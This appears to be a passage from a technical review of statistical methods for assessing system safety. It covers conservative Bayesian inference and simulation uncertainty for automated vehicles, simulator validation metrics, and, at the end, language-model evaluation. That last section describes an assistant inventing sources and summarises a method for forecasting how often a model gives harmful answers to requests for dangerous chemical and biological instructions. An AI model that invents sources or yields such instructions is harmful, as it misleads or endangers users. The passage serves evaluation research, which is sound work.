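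In the worst case behind the figure of 0.0037, the shuttle fails on about one wet night in 14 and never fails in any other condition. Such a shuttle would have a 5% chance of passing all 40 wet-night tests. Many engineers would find this pattern implausible, since the same software drives the shuttle in all weather. If the developer can defend the claim that wet nights are at most ten times as dangerous as dry days, the worst case must also include dry-day failures, which the 1,200 dry-day tests make unlikely. The bound then falls to about 0.002, which meets the target at the same joint confidence. One defensible belief can therefore change the result, as long as the calculation adds no beliefs that the developer doesn't hold.

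### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a general method for using a few such beliefs. The analyst states only the probabilities that the evidence supports and considers every prior consistent with them. These priors form a credal set, as in Walley's model, but the analyst reports only the result under the least favourable prior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to automated vehicles. Their analyst states one main belief: before testing, there is a probability c that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The analyst wants to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding limit, b. After N tests without a failure, the lowest probability that the claim is true is

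c(1 − ε)^N / [c(1 − ε)^N + (1 − c)(1 − b)^N]

The worst prior has only two possible values. It gives probability c to a system that just meets the goal and the remaining probability to one that just misses the limit. Worse systems would be easier to detect because they would be less likely to pass every test. A two-value prior is unrealistic, but no prior consistent with the stated belief gives a lower result.

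Suppose design reviews had made the shuttle's developer 80% confident, before testing, that the failure probability was at most 0.0005. A system with a failure probability of 0.0005 has a 0.37 probability of passing 2,000 tests, compared with 0.007 for a system at the target of 0.0025. The formula then gives at least 99.5% confidence that the shuttle meets its target.

A prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for confidence in a limit differs from the worst prior for the expected failure rate, and that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the tests continue, because the analyst has stated no belief about values below the goal.

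Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for doubt about whether test results are independent. In the extreme case of dependence, a system either fails every test in a sequence or passes them all. If it fails 1% of the time, it has a 99% chance of passing any number of consecutive tests, so a long run of passes is little more evidence of reliability than a short one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make results extremely optimistic.

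*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. It finds that, if a log counts failures without recording their type, even cautious use of the counts can give dangerously optimistic conclusions. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) uses past safe operation to build confidence in future safety, so that an operator can expand a service in stages.

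### Moving evidence to a new environment

Conservative Bayesian inference can also use evidence from a different environment. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatal accident, which in their example is enough to support a claim with 95% confidence. The developer then wants to make the same claim in a second city, and believes it is no more dangerous than the first. If the developer is certain of this, the car needs no further driving. If the developer is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million fatality-free miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million more.

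The last figure is more than the first city required because the developer started with a strong belief about safety in the first city but has only a comparison to rely on in the second. Driving more in the first city helps only up to a point. Beyond that, an extremely good record there makes it more likely that the first city is unusually easy, and the 20% doubt about the comparison starts to dominate.

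*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies this idea to a vehicle moving from winter to summer driving. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter profile and 9% of the summer one, and the researchers use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence, in each season, that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. The claim being assessed is that the summer failure probability is at most 0.001. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report that adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in this claim from 0.844 to about 0.899, and that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

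Those confidence values are too high to be worst cases. The stated beliefs also allow a prior with a 10% probability that the vehicle never fails in winter but narrowly misses the summer limit. Under the worst prior of this kind, the confidence is 0.847 with the winter scenarios and 0.827 without them. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. This supports the paper's main conclusion that evidence from the old environment helps, but is worth much less than the same amount from the new one.

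### Popov's objection

Popov extends the criticism of models that do not separate conditions to this method, because the formula above includes the number of tests but not their conditions. The table gives the probability that the accident rate is below each limit for the earlier example of 500 accident-free miles, many of them in the most dangerous condition. The last two columns contain the published results for conservative Bayesian inference and a recalculation.

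| Limit per mile | Before driving | Model with five conditions | Model without conditions | Conservative, published | Conservative, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.002 | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.560 | 0.536 | 0.412 |
| 0.003 | 0.821 | 0.763 | 0.912 | 0.926 | 0.821 |

The published value of 0.926 can't be a worst case, because the model without conditions gives a lower value, 0.912, and its prior is in the set of priors being considered. The published figures match a calculation that assigns the 82% prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.003 to a rate of 0.001 instead, which is a much stronger belief. The recalculation uses only the stated confidence in each limit. The worst prior then puts the safe systems exactly at the limit and the unsafe ones just above it. Accident-free miles can't distinguish between them, so the confidence stays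 at its prior value.

The correction narrows the gap but does not remove it. With five conditions, confidence falls below its starting value after a clean record, which cannot happen in a model with a single failure probability. Popov's main point therefore stands if the 500 miles are evidence of how people will use the cars.

Popov also finds the method too sensitive to accidents. Two accidents in the 500 miles reduce the confidence in the strictest limit from 0.028 to about one in a million, whereas the five-condition model gives 0.022. In a keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) repeated both criticisms and called the method too "brittle" for practical use.

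Researchers who develop the method have answered these criticisms only indirectly. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, write that a prior that is conservative under one statistical model may not be under another. They also defend extreme results after failures, arguing that if the analyst's beliefs do not rule out a very unreliable system, low confidence correctly shows that the evidence is too weak. In their 2026 paper, they apply the method to one fixed set of operating conditions with a stable profile, such as dry urban driving by day within a narrow range of speeds. They add that alternative approaches typically need complete priors, more detailed data or validated simulation models.

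Restricting the claim to one set of conditions avoids Popov's objection, but the developer still has to combine the results for all the other conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* proposes, as future work, carrying uncertainty about the profile through to the final claim. Its current method uses the profile only to help justify the 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous.

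Worst-case bounds can already account for a known difference between the test mix and the profile if the worst-case prior can concentrate failures in any of the conditions. Suppose again that 5% of the shuttle's trips are on wet nights. A shuttle that failed on 5% of those trips and on no others would have a failure probability of 0.0025, right at the limit. It would pass all 40 wet-night tests with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or 0.13, instead of the 0.007 in the earlier calculation. With the same test record and the same 80% prior belief, the worst-case confidence that the shuttle meets its target falls from 99.5% to about 92%.

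### What conservatism costs

A developer who knows nothing about the profile has to assume that any condition could make up all of real use, so every condition needs as many tests as the whole system would need under a matched profile. For the shuttle's target at 95% confidence, that is about 1,200 tests in each of four conditions, or 4,800 in total. With 32 conditions, it would be more than 38,000. Even rough limits on the shares considerably reduce the number of tests. For example, with its log of 200 trips, the shuttle needs only a few dozen more wet-night tests.

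The amount of testing that conservative Bayesian inference requires depends on the analyst's stated beliefs. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many fatality-free miles would show, with 95% confidence, that automated cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The standard bound requires 275 million miles. An analyst who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, but one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

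The method requires many more miles of driving when failures occur. To support a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues assume 43 fatal accidents and find that the cars would need to drive 79 billion miles, even with the strong prior belief, compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation.

Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper calculates how many more tests a system needs when the analyst is willing to defend only part of a prior. With a uniform prior, the system needs 4,602 failure-free demands to support a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 correctly. The researchers then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and use the worst prior that agrees with them. The requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end.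 It falls back toward 4,602 as the analyst divides the prior into more and more ranges.

A strong prior belief in a vehicle's safety reduces the test miles required, but the reduction is justified only if evidence supports the belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety monitors could provide this evidence, since they can stop a vehicle when its main software fails and are easier to verify than machine learning. Popov replies that existing monitors are far from perfect, and that accidents in road tests are too common for calculations based on millions of accident-free miles to be very useful. If that is right, few developers could honestly claim 90% prior confidence. In the comparison with human drivers, the reduction shrinks as prior confidence falls, and below about 50% the method requires more fatality-free miles than the standard bound.

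## Simulation results with estimated traffic inputs and few physical measurements

Most developers cannot drive enough miles to show that accidents are very rare, so they also test their vehicles in simulation. However many simulations they run, the estimated failure probability can still be wrong, because the traffic model is fitted to a limited amount of recorded driving and the simulated vehicle may not brake or steer like the real one.

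### Input uncertainty

The inputs of a traffic simulation are random quantities, such as the speed of a car that cuts in and the gap it leaves. The simulation draws them from probability distributions that a developer has fitted to recorded values. The fitted distributions differ from the true ones because the recorded data are finite, and this error carries through to the simulated failure probability. Simulation researchers call the resulting uncertainty "input uncertainty".

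Write θ̂ for the simulated failure probability and F̂ for the fitted input model. The variance of θ̂ has two parts:

Var(θ̂) = Var(E[θ̂ | F̂]) + E[Var(θ̂ | F̂)]

The first part, input uncertainty, is how much the result would vary between developers who each recorded their own data, fitted their own model and then ran the simulator indefinitely. The second part, simulation uncertainty, is the variation between batches of runs that use the same fitted model. The usual confidence interval for a simulation result includes only the second part. Chen, Lam and Liu (2024) explain in *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band* that simulation uncertainty is easy to estimate from the spread of the runs. Input uncertainty is much harder to estimate because a developer normally has only one data set.

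More computation reduces simulation uncertainty, and more real-world data reduces input uncertainty, as Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020) point out in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*. A developer can compare the variance from each source to decide whether to run more simulations or collect more data.

Suppose the shuttle's developer simulates 100,000 trips in the same proportions as the log of 200 real trips, so that 2,000 are on wet nights. The simulated shuttle fails on 40 of the wet-night trips and 60 of the other 98,000, a failure probability of 0.001. The table shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the wet-night share in the log and how much from the simulated trips.

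| Real trips in the log | Simulated trips | Standard deviation from the log | Standard deviation from the runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100,000 | 0.00019 | 0.00010 | 0.00022 |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 | 0.00019 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.00006 | 0.00010 | 0.00012 |

Ten times as many runs reduce the total by about a tenth, while a log ten times as long nearly halves it.

### Reusing simulation runs by reweighting them

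The bootstrap estimates input uncertainty by imitating the collection of new data. The developer samples the recorded values with replacement to make a new data set of the same size, refits the input model and runs the simulator again. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The method is simple, but 1,000 repetitions require 1,000 times as many simulation runs as the original estimate.

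Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, avoid the extra runs. They run the simulator once and then change how much each run counts. If run j had inputs xⱼ, the failure probability under the b-th refitted model is

θ̂_b = (1/n) × the sum over all n runs of f(xⱼ) × p_b(xⱼ)/p̃(xⱼ)

Here f(xⱼ) is 1 if the run ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, p_b is the probability density of the inputs under the refitted model, and p̃ is the density from which the developer originally drew them. Runs whose inputs are more likely under the refitted model get more weight.

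For the shuttle, resampling the log changes the weights of the four conditions. If a resampled log contains eight wet nights instead of four, each simulated wet night gets a weight of 2 and every other trip a weight of 0.96/0.98. The estimate rises from 0.0010 to 0.0014. About 95% of resampled logs contain between one and eight wet nights, which gives an interval from 0.0007 to 0.0014. Uncertainty from the simulation runs alone would give an interval from 0.0008 to 0.0012.

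The method also works with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The developer draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in traffic and gives each resulting crash a smaller weight to compensate. The density p̃ in the formula is then the one that favours dangerous inputs. In earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, importance sampling needed only a thousandth of the usual number of runs.

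Every repetition reweights the same runs, so the interval largely leaves out simulation uncertainty. There must be enough runs to make that uncertainty negligible. Some weights can also become enormous if a refitted model assigns high probability to inputs that were rare in the original runs. Huang and colleagues treat such weights as a warning that the input model is unreliable. Resampling a log cannot produce conditions missing from the log, such as snow.

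The resampling method also matters when there is very little data. Huang and colleagues fitted an exponential distribution to ten values and calculated 95% intervals for its mean. Resampling the recorded values gave intervals that contained the true mean 85% of the time. Drawing new values from the fitted distribution raised this to 92%, though this method had an advantage because the true distribution was exponential. With 100 values, coverage was close to 95% for both methods.

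Xie and colleagues instead reduce the computation by running the simulator at a limited number of input settings and fitting an equation that predicts its average output at other settings. The developer can then evaluate the equation for thousands of resampled data sets with almost no computation. Their interval includes the equation's approximation error. *Orthogonal Bootstrap* (Liu, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) calculates the largest part of the bootstrap's result with a formula and simulates only the remainder. For suitably smooth problems, the number of repetitions then no longer has to grow with the size of the data set.

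### Intervals that ignore the data

Huang and colleagues tested their method by estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5. This probability is known to be about 2.9 in ten million, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for that of a rare crash. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they generated a data set, estimated the mean and standard deviation from it, and used 10,000 simulation runs to estimate the probability. They then counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true probability.

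| Data points | Intervals containing the truth, runs only | With input uncertainty | Average width, runs only | Average width, with input uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 0.29 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 0.09 | 0.77 |

Interval widths are given as multiples of the true probability. With 100 data points, an interval that achieves its stated coverage is 46 times as wide as that probability. The narrow interval misses the true probability 98% of the time, although it looks much more useful.

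A small error in a fitted distribution causes a large relative error in the probabilities of rare events, which lie far out in its tail. With 100 data points, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%. If the true value is 1 and a developer estimates 1.07, the calculated probability of exceeding 5 is five times too high.

More runs make the narrow interval less reliable. With 10,000 data points, the error from the data has a standard deviation of about 19% of the true probability, but the interval from 10,000 runs extends only about 5% either side of the estimate, so it contains the true probability about one time in five. With a million runs, it would extend only 0.5% either side and contain the true probability about one time in 50. A developer would need about 140,000 data points, however fast the simulator runs, to know this probability to within 10% at 95% confidence.

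Including input uncertainty made a smaller but still important difference with real traffic data. Huang and colleagues simulated an automated vehicle as another car changed lanes in front of it at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). They fitted the distance between the cars and the time to collision to 12,304 recorded manoeuvres. With input uncertainty included, the upper confidence limit for the crash probability was about 1.5 times as high as the limit from the simulation runs alone. As they increased the number of runs towards 100,000, the interval from the runs kept shrinking, but the interval for input uncertainty settled at a constant width.

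### What 63 hours of driving can support

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, applied the same idea to three kinds of motorway and road scenario. Their data came from 63 hours of driving, in which 20 drivers each drove a 50 km route six times. They counted how often each kind of scenario occurred per hour and fitted a distribution to details such as speeds and gaps. They then simulated a basic adaptive cruise control 10,000 times in each kind of scenario. Multiplying the frequency by the crash probability gives the expected number of crashes per hour.

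| Scenario | Occurrences per hour | Crash probability | Standard deviation from limited data | Standard deviation from limited runs | Crashes per hour, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.0073 | 0.0015 | 0.00013 | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 0.00009 | 0.009 ± 0.007 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.0092 | 0.0051 | 0.00013 | 0.043 ± 0.024 |

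The crash rates are high because the controller is simple and the simulated driver never intervenes. The comparison between the two sources of uncertainty is more informative. Limited data contributed 11 to 38 times as much uncertainty to the crash probability as the limited number of simulation runs did.

Most of the uncertainty came from the details of the scenarios. When a vehicle ahead brakes, for example, uncertainty about how often this happens accounted for only 7% of the variance in crashes per hour. Almost all the rest came from uncertainty about the crash probability, which depends on how hard the other vehicle brakes and at what speed. Even when a log is long enough to show how common a condition is, the failure probability in that condition can therefore remain uncertain, because crashes depend on its few most extreme cases.

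A single recording can visibly change the estimated risk. After almost 37 hours of recording, the test car, travelling at 27.9 metres per second, approached a vehicle travelling at 11.5 metres per second, and the estimated risk of approaching a slower vehicle rose sharply. A developer who had stopped recording an hour earlier would have reported a lower figure.

The estimated crash probabilities also tended to fall as de Gelder and Op den Camp used more of the data. They fitted the distributions by kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve over every recorded value and adds the curves together. With few recordings, the curves have to be wide to fill the gaps between them, which makes extreme values seem too common. Here the error is cautious because it overstates the crash risk, but the bootstrap interval doesn't reflect it. Resampling measures how much estimates scatter and can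 miss an error that shifts all of them in the same direction.

### The choice of distribution

A bootstrap normally refits the same type of distribution every time, so it also does not capture the uncertainty about which type is right. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, show how large this uncertainty can be. They fitted 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German motorways separately with kernel density estimation and with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to reshape a simple bell-shaped distribution until it matches the data. They then simulated the same driver model with inputs from each fitted distribution.

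The estimated collision probability was about 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with the normalizing flow. The normalizing flow fitted the recordings better overall, but the two methods fitted the most extreme recordings, which matter most for collisions, about equally well once they had more than 40% of the data. The fit therefore gave little basis for choosing between them. The true collision probability for this driver model is unknown, so the researchers don't say which estimate is closer. Repeating the kernel estimate 50 times with all the data gave almost identical results, but the variation among these repeats does not capture the 40-fold difference between the methods.

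The same thing can happen with much simpler distributions. If a logistic and a normal distribution both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their cumulative probabilities differ by at most about 0.023, and 100 data points would often be too few to tell them apart. But the logistic distribution's probability of exceeding 5 is about 0.0001, 400 times that of the normal. The good coverage in Huang and colleagues' test depended on fitting a normal distribution to normally distributed data.

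*Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (2025) warns that fitting the wrong type of distribution causes a bias that persists even in large data sets. It describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fitted an exponential distribution to service times with two peaks, and the resulting intervals contained the true value far too rarely. The paper proposes building confidence sets directly from the data, without assuming a type of distribution. This avoids the bias for averages, but rare crashes remain a problem. A crash may require a value more extreme than any recorded, and a distribution built only from recorded values gives such values zero probability.

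A developer can at least calculate the failure probability with several distributions that fit the data about equally well, and report the range. Like a prior-sensitivity interval, this range leaves out sampling error, so the developer should also report the bootstrap interval for each distribution.

Besides fitted distributions, a simulator may include learned models of how other drivers react or how a control program makes decisions. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, extended the bootstrap to these learned models. Their test simulation had two input distributions and two learned functions, each fitted to 50 observations. Intervals that ignored all fitting errors contained the true average in 61 of 100 repetitions. Including uncertainty about the input distributions raised this to 82,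 and adding uncertainty about the learned functions raised it to 87. Some of the remaining misses probably come from bias, because using the fitted version of one function consistently shifted the estimates.

Their method also divides the variance among the parts, showing a developer which one most needs more data. Data collection and computing time often share a budget. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) explains how to divide that budget step by step when the aim is to find the best of several designs. For a safety estimate like those from the 63 hours of driving, almost all of the budget should go to recording more traffic.

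### Measuring the gap between simulator and vehicle

Even with perfect traffic data, a simulated vehicle may respond differently from the real one. Developers check this with physical tests, but each one takes time and equipment, so they may have only a few measurements. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008), in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, measure the disagreement with the area validation metric:

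d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

F(x) is the predicted probability that the response is at most x, and Sₙ(x) is the share of the n measurements that are at most x. The metric d is the area between the curves of F and Sₙ. This area equals the Wasserstein distance, which researchers also use to compare driving scenarios.

Suppose the simulator predicts that the shuttle needs exactly 40 m to stop from a certain speed on a wet road. Three physical tests give 41, 43 and 45 m. For a single predicted value, the area is the average distance from the prediction to the measurements, (1 + 3 + 5)/3, or 3 m.

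The metric is in metres, so an engineer can judge whether a value is large. It has no settings to choose and works even with one measurement. It compares whole distributions instead of only their averages, so a simulator that predicts the right average braking distance but too little variation still scores above zero.

The area can be small even when predictions for individual situations are wrong. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a weather model that predicts summer temperatures in winter and winter temperatures in summer. Its temperatures for the whole year have exactly the right distribution, so the area is zero. Similarly, a simulator could predict short stops on worn tyres and long stops on new tyres, and still match the overall distribution of braking distances.

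Developers can guard against this by comparing each measurement with the prediction for its own conditions. They calculate the predicted probability of a value at or below the one they measured. If the predictions are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they all fall below 0.5, the real vehicle consistently stops sooner than predicted. The method also lets developers combine a few tests on wet roads with a few on dry ones. But it requires a predicted distribution for each test, and *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) points out that it does not work for a simulator that predicts a single value.

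The area is also biased upward when there are few measurements, much like the measured distance between two sets of shares. If braking distances were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m and the simulator predicted that distribution perfectly, three measurements would still give an average area of about 1.4 m.

### Why a vaguer prediction scores better

A developer may not know the road's grip precisely enough to predict a single braking distance. The developer could then predict a range, such as 39 to 44 m, without claiming which values are more likely. More generally, the developer can give lower and upper bounds for the distribution function of the distance. Engineers call this pair of bounds a probability box, and it describes a credal set containing every distribution between them.

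Ferson and colleagues extend the metric to such predictions by using the shortest distance at each point between the predicted bounds and the measurements, which can have bounds too. For the predicted range of 39 to 44 m, the measurements of 41 and 43 m lie inside and add nothing to the area. The measurement of 45 m lies 1 m outside, so the area is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33 m.

The area has fallen from 3 m to 0.33 m, although the vehicle and the measurements are the same. A prediction of 0 to 200 m would get a perfect score of zero. Ferson and colleagues defend this by distinguishing validity from precision. A range excludes fewer values than a single-value prediction does, so fewer measurements can contradict it, and penalizing it for not matching the measurements exactly would penalize modellers for reporting uncertainty. Oberkampf and Ferson (2007) add, in *Model Validation under Both Aleatory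 and Epistemic Uncertainty*, that a zero means only that there is no evidence of disagreement, not that agreement is perfect.

The defence is reasonable as long as nobody reads the area as a measure of quality. A developer should report the width of the prediction alongside the area. Ferson and colleagues also describe a second version of the metric, which gives the smallest and largest areas that any distribution within the bounds could produce. The largest is harder to calculate in general, but it takes only a few lines for simple ranges.

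| Predicted braking distance | Width | Smallest area | Largest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 39 to 44 m | 5 m | 0.33 m | 4 m |
| 38 to 46 m | 8 m | 0 m | 5 m |
| 0 to 200 m | 200 m | 0 m | 157 m |

The smallest area falls as the prediction becomes vaguer, but the width and the largest area rise. Vaguer measurements have the same effect. If each braking test were accurate only to within half a metre, the smallest area for the range of 39 to 44 m would fall from 0.33 to 0.17 m. A developer could therefore improve this score by using worse instruments, which is another reason to report the widths of both the prediction and the measurements.

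Ferson and colleagues recommend the smallest area for most purposes because it doesn't count imprecision in the data as model error. For a safety claim, the largest area is often more relevant because the claim depends on how wrong the simulator could be.

### From braking distance to failure probability

*Quantitative model validation techniques* criticizes the area metric for having no clear threshold at which to reject a model. A fixed threshold would make little sense, because the acceptable error depends on what the simulator is for. A 3 m error in braking distance may not matter on an empty road. But suppose that on wet nights the distance at which the shuttle detects a pedestrian is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 m and a standard deviation of 3 m, and that the shuttle hits anyone it detects too late to stop. Increasing the braking distance from 40 m to 43 m then raises the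 probability of a collision from 0.0004 to 0.01 per encounter, more than 20 times as high.

Oberkampf and Ferson therefore treat the area as epistemic uncertainty and add it to the prediction. In the simplest version, a prediction of 40 m with an area of 3 m becomes 37 to 43 m. This interval doesn't contain the measurement of 45 m, because the area is an average. It also extends as far below the prediction as above it, although every measurement was above the prediction.

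Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016), in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, use a modified version that corrects both faults. It calculates separate areas for measurements above and below the prediction, and applies a safety factor that grows when there are few of them. For k measurements, the factor is

1.25 + 3.3/k^(1/3)

For the three braking tests it is about 3.5, which gives an interval of 36.2 to 46.8 m. This interval includes all three measurements and extends further upward than downward. The probability of a collision could be anywhere from about 0.000002 to 0.14 per encounter, so the simulator on its own can't support any useful claim about this situation. The constants in the formula are a matter of judgement, and the interval has no exact confidence level.

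Choudhary and colleagues applied the method to a problem set by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. A fictional company has 450 storage tanks, with test data from only a few, and wants to know whether the chance that the stress in a tank exceeds the strength of its metal is below 0.001. The researchers used two nested loops. The outer loop picked values for the poorly known quantities from their ranges, and the inner loop drew the well-known ones at random. Fifty outer picks, with 200 runs each, produced 50 distributions of the stress, whose outer edges formed a probability box. The researchers then widened the box to allow for the mismatch with measurements and numerical errors in the simulator.

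The final failure probability was between 0 and 0.0034, and the researchers concluded that the tanks were not safe. Numerical error widened this range the most, followed by the mismatch between simulation and measurements. The result also depended strongly on the strength of the metal, which the company had measured at only ten places on a single tank. The researchers acknowledge that their intervals are much wider than those of a conventional analysis, but argue that this is appropriate when uncertainty comes mainly from lack of knowledge.

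More braking tests would narrow the interval only slightly while the simulator remains 3 m off. With 30 tests and the same average error, the interval would run from about 38 to 45 m. Correcting the simulator would help more. If the shuttle's developer changed the simulator's prediction to 43 m, the area for the three existing tests would fall to 1.3 m. However, the developer would have used those same tests to make the correction, so the smaller area is not evidence that the correction works at other speeds or on other roads. Ferson and colleagues distinguish calibration, which adjusts a model to fit data, from validation, which measures how correct the model is. To validate the corrected simulator, the developer needs new braking tests.

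## Language models: test prompts and real use

Testers can run a language model directly, without a simulator, on as many prompts as their budget allows, but they still have to choose the prompts. A model may answer one kind of request dishonestly and another kind honestly, so its measured rate of bad behaviour depends on the mix of prompts, just as the shuttle's failure probability depends on the mix of weather and daylight.

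### What an error bar includes

Suppose a developer wants to know how often an assistant invents sources. The developer writes 1,000 prompts, half asking for references on well-known topics and half on obscure ones. The assistant invents a source in 5 of the 500 answers on well-known topics and 100 of the 500 on obscure ones, or 10.5% overall. The usual standard error for a rate r measured on n prompts is √(r(1 − r)/n). Here it is about one percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of 8.6% to 12.4%.

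This interval reflects the limited number of prompts. With 100,000 prompts in the same proportions, it would shrink to between 10.3% and 10.7%. But if users rarely ask about obscure topics, the rate they experience is far below either interval. The table shows the rate recalculated from the original 1,000 prompts, treating each share as exactly known.

| Share of real requests about obscure topics | Rate of invented sources | 95% interval |
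|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.8% to 5.8% |
| 40% | 8.6% | 7.1% to 10.1% |

A developer who knows only that the share is between 5% and 20% should report a range of about 1.1% to 5.8%. More test prompts would narrow each interval in the table, but only data on real requests would show which row applies.

Most statistical guidance for language-model tests deals with the number of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate standard errors for test scores and for the difference between two models' scores. The formulas treat the test questions as a sample from a larger population, and they need adjusting when questions come in related groups. That population contains questions like those in the test, which may not resemble what users ask.

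The standard error is also unreliable for small samples. If the assistant invents no sources in 50 answers, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the usual bound after failure-free tests still allows a rate of up to 6%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package for small evaluations. Its developers chose frequentist methods. They agree that Bayesian methods are more principled for small samples and give the kind of probability statement that many people wrongly read into a confidence interval. They didn't test whether users would take the uncertainty into account when making decisions.

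HiBayES, the hierarchical method mentioned earlier, comes from the UK AI Security Institute. It helps when each task has only a few prompts, but like the other methods, it does not account for how often each task occurs in real use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests, even if the prompts are typical of real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem by using near misses. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on another attempt. The researchers call the chance of such an answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

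1. Collect a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one. A tester can do this by generating many answers, or more cheaply by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of queries that score at least as high.
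4. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of that share.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert this score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

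A simplified example with two measured points shows how the forecast grows. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter of its current value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
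|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.25) = 0.0056 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.69) = 0.021 | Forecast |

The same line also gives estimates of how many queries exceed a given threshold and of the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful. That chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

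Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors below are averages measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

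| Forecast | Error of the new method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. These large errors must mostly involve tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The forecasts do not include uncertainty intervals,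 which the researchers suggest adding in future work.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because a language model generated both sets from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study any other kind of difference, and that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

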